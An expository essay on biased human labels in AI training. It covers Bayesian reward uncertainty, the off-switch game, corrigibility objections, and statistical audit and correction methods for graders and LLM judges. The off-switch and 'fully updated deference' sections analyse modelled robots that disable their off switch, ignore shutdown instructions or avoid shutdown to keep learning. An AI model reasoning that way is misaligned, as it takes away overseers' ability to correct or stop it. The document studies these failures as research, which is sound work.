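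Confident wrong answers are familiar, like the grass, because the company's graders have seen thousands of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors by the designer to future work. They also note that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. And they note that a cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as the lava.

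### Does Bayesian uncertainty defeat Goodhart's law?

Armstrong argues in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) that a system that correctly represented its designers' uncertainty would have much less trouble with Goodhart's law. In his example, a robot heading for a flag loses points for running over a baby. If it takes this rule literally, it will steer around the baby and crush some vases. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. If it estimates that people care about one in six unfamiliar objects, it will choose a route that crushes fewer unfamiliar objects.

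People may be overconfident about such estimates, and Armstrong's robot can learn to correct for this too. Suppose its designers first say that one object in twelve matters. After the robot crushes too many valuable objects, they revise this to one in nine and then to one in six, where they stop. But in hindsight, they value one in three. The robot can notice that they keep underestimating and adopt the higher figure on its own.

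Here the robot learns about a systematic error that no one specified in advance, which the bias term did not allow. It can do this because it receives people's estimates beforehand and their verdicts afterward, and treats the verdicts as more accurate. If people also failed to notice the broken vases in hindsight, the robot would learn nothing about this error.

Correct beliefs solve one version of the problem, where an option looks best partly by luck. Suppose a hundred options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each proxy score is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The highest score averages about 3.5, but the true value of that option averages half as much. A Bayesian agent that knows both distributions halves the score and expects about 1.8, which is right on average.

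The *AISC team report*, written by participants in a 2023 research program, derives this result in general and then shows how it fails. If the agent's beliefs about the errors are wrong, it is again maximising a proxy, which is now the expected value under those beliefs. In the example, suppose the errors have a variance of 4 but the agent assumes 1. The highest score then averages 5.6, and the agent expects a true value of 2.8 but gets 1.1 on average. It would therefore wrongly turn down a safe alternative worth 2.

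Demski had raised this problem in a reply to Armstrong, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Bayesian guarantees usually require realizability, meaning that at least one hypothesis in the prior is true. Demski argues that the world is too complicated for any explicit prior to guarantee this. The learner without a bias term is a simple case. It gave zero probability to the possibility that the labels were biased, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

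An agent whose prior includes the true utility function may still act against it. Suppose the agent gives 40% probability to the true function and 30% to each of two wrong ones. One plan scores 1 on the true function and 0 on the others, and another plan does the reverse. Their expected scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent chooses the second plan, which gives people nothing they want. Demski points out that, in the worst case, the true function is guaranteed to influence the agent's choice only if its weight is above one half.

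Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary, and made three points. First, he defines the desired utility as whatever a specified process constructs from human judgments, so the correct answer is among the hypotheses by definition. Second, the agent need not foresee every problem, as long as it would recognise one when it arose. Third, the worst case assumes the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If losing something important is a disaster, the agent will protect it even at a low probability. In the example, if the second plan scored −10 on the true function, its expected score would be −3.4 and the agent would reject it.

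The third point seems right, but the designers have to know that people's values have this shape and build that into the model. The first avoids one problem but creates another, because somebody still has to choose the assumptions the process depends on, and those assumptions could be wrong.

Demski suggested that the hypotheses an agent takes seriously should largely agree, since they all generalise from the same data. This agreement would make the worst case less likely, though he did not think it was quite enough. Agreement is less reassuring when the data are biased labels, because hypotheses that fit them well will tend to share the bias.

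### Uncertainty and the off switch

Uncertainty about the objective could also make a system easier to correct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, though it doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, which gives the person an unknown utility U; switch itself off, which gives 0; or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

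If the person always makes the right decision, letting them decide is never worse than the robot's other choices. When the robot expects U to be positive, it gains

Δ = average of −U when U is negative × probability that U is negative

This is the harm the person would prevent. It is greater than zero whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

Including a bias term makes Δ much larger when the action's value is the v that the two learners estimated from biased labels. The learner without the term had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 after a hundred labels, which gives a Δ of about 10⁻²⁵. The learner with the term has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89, which gives a Δ of 0.09.

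The difference matters when the person can make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, the first robot expects to lose about 0.01 by leaving the switch alone, so it has a reason to disable it. The second robot still expects to gain 0.08 by leaving it alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot that is too confident in its estimates will be hard to correct, while one that isn't confident enough will be ineffective. They also note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool would be right to ignore the child.

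The robot must also be uncertain about the right thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with an example of a programming error. An action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person giving instructions knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, a wrong sign leads the robot to believe that the action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then expects at least 2 whatever θ is, so no instruction can change its choice, including an instruction to shut down. If θ is 1, the result is −50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the person can hope to gain in the other cases. The faulty robot assigns the right probabilities to θ, but it is certain of a wrong formula for the action's value.

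Carey also considers a robot hard-coded to obey a shutdown command. The person can then get 0.9 on average, because the robot's beliefs no longer matter once it receives the command. The advantage disappears if the robot can find a route to its goal that avoids the shutdown button.

The person at the switch may also share the bias in the labels. The robot gains from waiting only if it can learn something about U from the person's decision. If the person judges the action exactly as the graders did, the robot learns nothing beyond what it already knows from the labels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the switch is pressed for reasons unrelated to U, such as a lightning strike, waiting is never better than the best of the other two choices. A wide posterior therefore makes the robot defer only to someone who might know something about U that the labels don't show.

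### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to this approach is that the incentive to defer may not last. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as a response by MIRI, an AI safety institute, to the agenda of Russell's research center at Berkeley, where the off-switch argument originated. It gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. The AI is eager to learn more about people's preferences, but it is uncertain only about which color they prefer.

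In the general argument, an agent defers to a person because the person's decision contains information. A capable agent could get the same information in other ways, such as by studying how people behave. Once it has learned everything it can, the person's decision gives it no new information, so it no longer has a reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may avoid being switched off now so that it can finish learning and act on what it has learned.

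The robot with the bias term has an expected value of 0.80 if it acts at once and 0.88 if it lets a person who is wrong 1% of the time decide. It would have an incentive to disable the switch if it could then find out the true value for itself before choosing, because its expected value would rise to 0.89. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the switch is the robot's only source of information.

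Giving the agent uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't help. An agent that expects to learn nothing more will average over the remaining possibilities and act as if the average were its fixed objective. The robot with the bias term would do this if it had unlimited labels and nobody could tell it anything further about v. Its standard deviation would stay at 0.89, but it would act on the mean of 0.8.

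Defenders of the approach reply that the objection combines two separate problems. In its standard example, the agent's prior covers three utility functions, none of which is the one people actually have. If the prior included the true function and the agent updated correctly, it would resist shutdown only when shutdown was worse for people, given the evidence. An agent that is wrong about this has mistaken beliefs, which would be dangerous under almost any design. On this view, the real difficulties are choosing a good prior and keeping a powerful system's beliefs accurate, and "fully updated deference" is a confusing name for them.

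This diagnosis seems correct, but it removes much of the approach's appeal. Many researchers want systems that accept correction because they doubt that anyone can specify a prior and a learning method that lead to the right values. Utility uncertainty still requires someone to specify both, which is essentially Christiano's "easy goal inference problem".

Optimism is still reasonable if the limit of unlimited data is far away, or if research on human judgment can keep up with AI, so that the best available model of people's errors is always good enough. A capable system is also unlikely to stay wrong about obvious human preferences, such as not wanting to be killed. This argument is weaker for the quality of answers that the graders themselves misjudge.

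The disagreement is partly about which agent one has in mind. Suppose two agents each estimate that an action is worth 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first learned this from a hundred unbiased labels and is correct. The second learned it from a hundred biased labels, and its action is really worth −0.5. A person who is right 99% of the time then tries to switch each agent off. This raises each agent's probability that the action is harmful from about 10⁻²³ to about 10⁻²¹, so both conclude that the person has made a mistake. Only the first is right to ignore the person, even though both made the same calculation.

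If both agents had allowed for a label bias with B = 1, they would have started with a 19% probability that the action was harmful, and the person's attempt to switch them off would have raised it to 96%. Both would then have accepted being switched off. This would have prevented a loss of 0.5 for the second agent, but the first would have given up an action worth 1.0 whenever the person switched it off by mistake. Neither agent can determine from its labels whether it needs this safeguard.

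## What outside evidence exposes label bias, and how much is needed?

To find out which of the two agents had learned from biased labels, somebody would need an anchor, a measurement of the true objective from outside the labeling process. An audit compares the two. It takes a sample of labeled answers, measures each one again with the anchor and averages the differences. If a label is v + b + e as before, and the anchor is v + g + η, where g is the anchor's own bias and η its noise, then

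label − anchor = (b − g) + (e − η)

The true value cancels and the noise averages out, so the average difference approaches b − g. This equals b if the anchor has no bias, and zero if the anchor has the same bias as the graders, however large that bias is. The anchor must therefore not share the graders' bias, and this matters more than its precision. A noisy anchor only requires a larger audit, whereas a second team of equally hurried graders would approve the first team's grades every time.

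### Four kinds of anchor

| Anchor | What it can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification (tests, proofs, answer keys) | Answers with a formal standard of correctness | The standard leaves something out, or no answer meets it |
| Later outcomes | Forecasts, advice, medical decisions | They arrive late, depend partly on luck, and may go unrecorded |
| Expert audits | Facts and reasoning that need training to judge | They are expensive, and experts can share the raters' tastes |
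| The same raters with more time, information or AI help | Mistakes due to haste or ignorance | Preferences that survive reflection stay hidden, and an AI assistant adds errors of its own |

Exact verification comes closest to an unbiased anchor, but only for what it verifies. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training produced programs that passed simple tests without being correct. Verification can also be too strict to be useful. Afrin and Shihab tried the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but their small language model wrote no programs that passed, so the tests could not distinguish better programs from worse ones.

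Later outcomes are useful for questions that nobody can settle today. But the process that produced the labels may also affect the records of those outcomes, as it probably did with the recorded illnesses that Obermeyer and colleagues compared with medical spending.

Experts know more than ordinary raters, but a confident tone may sway them too. The company could reduce this risk by hiding the original grade from the experts and having someone restate each answer in neutral words before they judge it. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) warns that even expert "gold-standard" labels are not always accurate.

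Giving the original raters more time is a good test of whether haste caused the bias. If they still prefer a confident tone after an hour with a reference book, though, the audit will find no difference. An AI assistant can help them find sources, but one trained on the company's grades would reintroduce the same bias.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Each audited answer gives one pair, a label and an anchor measurement. If the differences have a standard deviation of sd, the average of n differences has a standard error of sd/√n. A test at the 5% level reports a bias when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true bias must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Solving for n gives

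n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × sd²/bias² ≈ 7.85 × sd²/bias²

With a standard deviation of 1, detecting an average bias of 0.2 takes about 200 pairs. At ten minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work, which is little for a company that has already paid for tens of thousands of grades. Halving the bias quadruples the number of pairs needed, so a bias of 0.1 takes about 785 pairs and a bias of 0.05 about 3,100.

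Bias can exist even if an audit doesn't detect it. With 200 pairs, the 95% interval extends 0.14 to either side of the average difference. If the average were 0.05, the bias could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.19, and the company should report that range instead of saying that its graders passed.

### What an average can hide

The graders give confident wrong answers 5 points too many and hesitant right ones 3 points too few. If three in eight answers are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the average bias is

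3/8 × 5 − 5/8 × 3 = 0

An audit of any size would then find no average bias, even though the grades rank the wrong answers above the right ones. Checking the individual differences would show a standard deviation of about 4, whereas grading noise alone would give 1.

Bias is harder to detect when it affects only a rare group of answers. Suppose the graders overrate 5% of answers by one point and judge the rest without bias, again with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The average bias is only 0.05, and detecting it in a random sample would take about 3,300 pairs. An auditor who suspected that group and sampled it directly would need only about ten pairs.

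If the company tests 20 unbiased groups at the usual 5% level, it will get one false alarm on average. A stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% raises the requirement to about 15 pairs per group, or 300 in total, to detect a bias of one point. Collecting that many pairs is feasible, but the tests find only biases that correspond to a group somebody has thought to define.

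When a company compares two AI models, each model's answers form a separate group. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that an audit shared between the groups can then be badly misleading. An AI judge graded answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw verdicts.

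A standard correction for such verdicts is

accuracy = (approval rate − f)/(s − f)

where s is the share of right answers that the judge approves and f is the share of wrong answers that it approves. An auditor can estimate both from answers whose correctness is known. To save labels, one might estimate them once and use them for both models. When Fiedler did this, the corrected result put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

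The correction failed because the judge's error rates depended on which model wrote the answers. The difference between its approval rates for right and wrong answers (s − f) was only 0.09 for Gemma 3, compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. To see how this enlarges the error, suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and the judge approves 80% of right answers from either. It also approves 50% of the first model's wrong answers but only 30% of the second's. The approval rates are then 68% and 60%, a false gap of 8 points. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives accuracies of 60% and 33%, a false gap of 27 points.

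### Auditing the answers that optimisation selects

Optimisation can make a rare kind of answer the usual output. Suppose the graders overrate one answer in a hundred by 3 points, enough for it to beat every ordinary answer. A random audit of 200 answers would include about two overrated ones, and the average bias would be 0.03, which takes about 9,500 pairs to detect. If the company samples 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest predicted grade, it will choose an overrated answer 63% of the time. The average bias in the answers users see is then 1.9, and an audit of about ten of those answers would probably reveal it.

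The sample should therefore come from the current system's outputs, after selection or training, and the company should repeat the audit whenever the system changes. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators approved far more wrong answers after training than before, so an audit done before training would have greatly understated how often they did so.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn this into a procedure. They learn how an AI judge's cheap scores relate to a more expensive label on one model's answers. For every new model, they collect a few expensive labels and test whether the learned relation still gives the right average. If it doesn't, they refit it or decline to report the new model's quality. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the relation held for three other models but overestimated the quality of a deliberately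 unhelpful one by 0.31, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

The expensive labels in this test came from GPT-5, not from people. The audit could therefore detect differences between the cheap judge and GPT-5, but not a bias they shared.

### Combining many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

Besides detecting a bias, an audit can correct an average for it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

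estimate = average cheap label − average of (cheap label − trusted label)

The first average covers a large number N of unaudited answers, and the second covers the n audited ones. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(cheap − trusted)/n + Var(cheap)/N)

For example, suppose the company's grades for 10,000 answers average 6.2, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The company audits 200 more answers and finds that its grades exceed the trusted values by 1.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The combined estimate is 6.2 − 1.3 = 4.9, with an interval from 4.76 to 5.04. The grades alone would have given an interval from 6.17 to 6.23. The 200 trusted values alone would have been unbiased, but if they have a standard deviation of 2, their interval would be about twice as wide as the combined one. Matching the combined interval without the company's grades would take about 770 audits.

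The method assumes nothing about how the cheap labels err, but it does assume that the audited and unaudited answers come from the same distribution. The company can ensure this by choosing the audited answers at random. If it audited only answers that users had complained about, it would probably subtract too much. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against adjusting an AI judge using the audited answers, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is on other answers.

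The cheap labels don't always help. The graders' errors on the two kinds of answers in the original example, +5 and −3, are further apart than the true values, 2 and 8. The basic method would give a wider interval there than the audits alone. A later version called PPI++ therefore uses

estimate = average trusted label + λ × (average cheap label, unaudited − average cheap label, audited)

and chooses λ to make the interval as narrow as possible. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the cheap labels. With a well-chosen λ, the precision is roughly that of

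effective number = n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

trusted labels, where N is now the total number of answers and ρ is the correlation between cheap and trusted labels. If ρ² is 0.4, 100 audits can never be worth more than 167, even with unlimited cheap labels. Arawjo's simulations suggest that an AI judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth the trouble below 0.2.

All of this corrects only the average and leaves the individual grades unchanged. A chatbot trained on those grades would still learn to sound confident. The company could fit a second model to the 200 differences and subtract its predictions from the grades. Those predictions would be uncertain where audits were sparse, but that uncertainty would at least be about the graders' bias.

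### Choosing what to audit by design

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed for social scientists who label documents with language models, is closely related. It replaces each label with

corrected label = g + (R/π) × (trusted label − g)

Here g is a prediction of the trusted label, R is 1 if an expert audited the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the audit probability the researchers chose for that item. If they audit 100 of 10,000 documents at random, π is 0.01.

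The correction works even when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose it predicts 7 for an item whose true value is 2, and the item has a 1% chance of being audited. The corrected label is 7 if nobody audits the item and 7 + 100 × (2 − 7) = −493 if somebody does. Neither is a good estimate alone, but their average over the random choice of what to audit is 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × (−493) = 2, the true value. The errors cancel in the same way for any g, however biased, so researchers can use the corrected labels in averages and regressions.

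The probability of an audit can differ between items as long as the researchers know it for each one. The company could audit 10% of confident answers and 1% of the others, which would give it more evidence about the group it distrusts without distorting the overall average. But every item must have some chance of being audited. A system that sends only uncertain cases to an expert breaks this rule because it never audits confident errors.

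Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. One task was to estimate what share of a collection was misinformation, using a language model that classified 77.6% of the items correctly. Nominal 95% intervals based on the model's labels alone contained the true share 0.6% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the corrected intervals contained it 96.2% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, the correction still removed the bias but barely reduced the typical error (4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone).

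### Corrections in the evaluation of AI systems

Arawjo gives an example in which careful researchers would have published a false result. A panel of six AI judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with trained raters was "substantial" by a common standard. The panel's raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and slightly underrated another. After a prediction-powered correction based on the 30 essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

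Across 300 random samples of 30, the corrected analysis reported a false difference 3.7% of the time. In simulations with numerical scores, Arawjo found that uncorrected scores were most likely to give false results when the judge agreed closely with people. This is plausible, since even a small bias is statistically significant when the judge's scores have little noise.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models. They kept a random 10% of the votes, about 41 to 49 per pair, and used AI judges for the rest. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, uncorrected 90% intervals for the win rate never contained the true value. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should.

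However, those intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and the true win rates were all between 45% and 52%, so the corrected results could not show which model people preferred. The human votes alone would give intervals about 25 points wide by the usual formula. The judges in this test were too inaccurate to add much. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 68% of the time on a similar task, and trains a classifier to predict when it will agree.

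In both studies, people's preferences are the trusted labels. The correction removes the AI judge's deviations from those preferences, but any liking people have for flattery or a confident tone stays in the result. To measure correctness, the company would have to replace the votes with checked facts.

### When the anchor is noisy too

For many answers, the best available anchor is another imperfect score. The anchor's noise then looks like an error that all the judges share, as in Afrin and Shihab's measurements of reward-model panels. If the panel's average score has error ē and the anchor has an independent error η, the measured variance of the panel's error is Var(ē) + Var(η).

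Their remedy is a second anchor. Instead of squaring the difference from one anchor, they multiply the differences from two:

(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂

If all these errors average zero and are independent of one another, the last three terms average zero and only Var(ē) remains. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.87 to 1.63 as the anchor's noise variance grew from 0.25 to 1, while the estimate from two anchors stayed at 0.62.

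This estimate requires the errors of the panel and the two anchors to be independent. An error that the anchors share, but the panel doesn't, remains in the last term and makes the panel look worse than it is. An error that the panel shares with an anchor is more dangerous because it can hide the panel's bias. Let ē = c + u, where c is a bias toward confident answers, and suppose the first anchor has the same bias while the second has none. The product then averages Var(u), which omits c. The bias would be hidden just as completely if both anchors shared it.

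Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models and found that their scores had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended questions. If both scores were the true value plus independent noise, the correlation could not be negative. So at least one of the models was not a usable anchor for those questions, but the scores didn't show which. The measured loss from picking the panel's favorite answer was 4.0 with one model as the anchor and 7.3 with the other.

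The experiment on school mathematics problems used an exact check of the final answers as both the true objective and the first anchor, and a reward model as the second anchor. Therefore, only the simulation tested the method with two noisy anchors.

The aim was to guarantee a limit on how far the panel could overrate the answer it picked. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was valid but uninformative. The estimated error variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. As a result, in all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidates, the limit was no lower than the largest error the scale permitted. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

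That is 500 times the 200 pairs from the earlier calculation. Those 200 pairs are enough to detect an average bias of a given size when the differences have a known, moderate spread. The guarantee needs more because it has to bound a variance while assuming little about the errors beyond their maximum size. A company that only wants to know whether its graders overrate confident answers can use the smaller audit.

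### Reporting results without an anchor

Sometimes nobody can check the answers, or the outcome is years away. The company can still show how its conclusion depends on the bias. Suppose its graders give chatbot X an average of 7.2 and chatbot Y an average of 6.8, with a 95% interval for the difference from 0.3 to 0.5. A bias that raises both averages equally does not matter here. What matters is how much more the graders overrate one chatbot than the other. If that amount is at most β in either direction, the interval widens by β at each end:

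| Largest assumed difference in bias, β | Range for X's true lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 to 1.0 |

The company can then report that X is better unless the graders overrate X by at least 0.3 points more than they overrate Y. Readers can judge whether that is likely. If X sounds much more confident than Y, graders who are several points off on some answers could easily make an error of that size. Unlimited grades would raise the 0.3 threshold only to 0.4.

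For yes-or-no verdicts, the company can put ranges into the correction formula Fiedler used. If an AI judge approves 70% of answers, and the company assumes it approves 80% to 95% of right answers and 10% to 30% of wrong ones, the true accuracy lies between 62% and 86%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses limits on how bad a judge can be, as constraints in a maximum-likelihood estimate.

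A range gives no bias more weight than another, so people who disagree about the graders can read different rows of the same table. A prior on the bias with standard deviation B instead averages over possible biases and produces a single interval. The limits of the range are still assumptions, and the company should state them before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to stop at the last row where X wins. It could start by auditing answers that contain checkable facts and use the largest bias it finds in any group as β for the advice it can't check. The graders may be more biased about that advice than about facts, which is a good reason to publish the threshold as well as the range.
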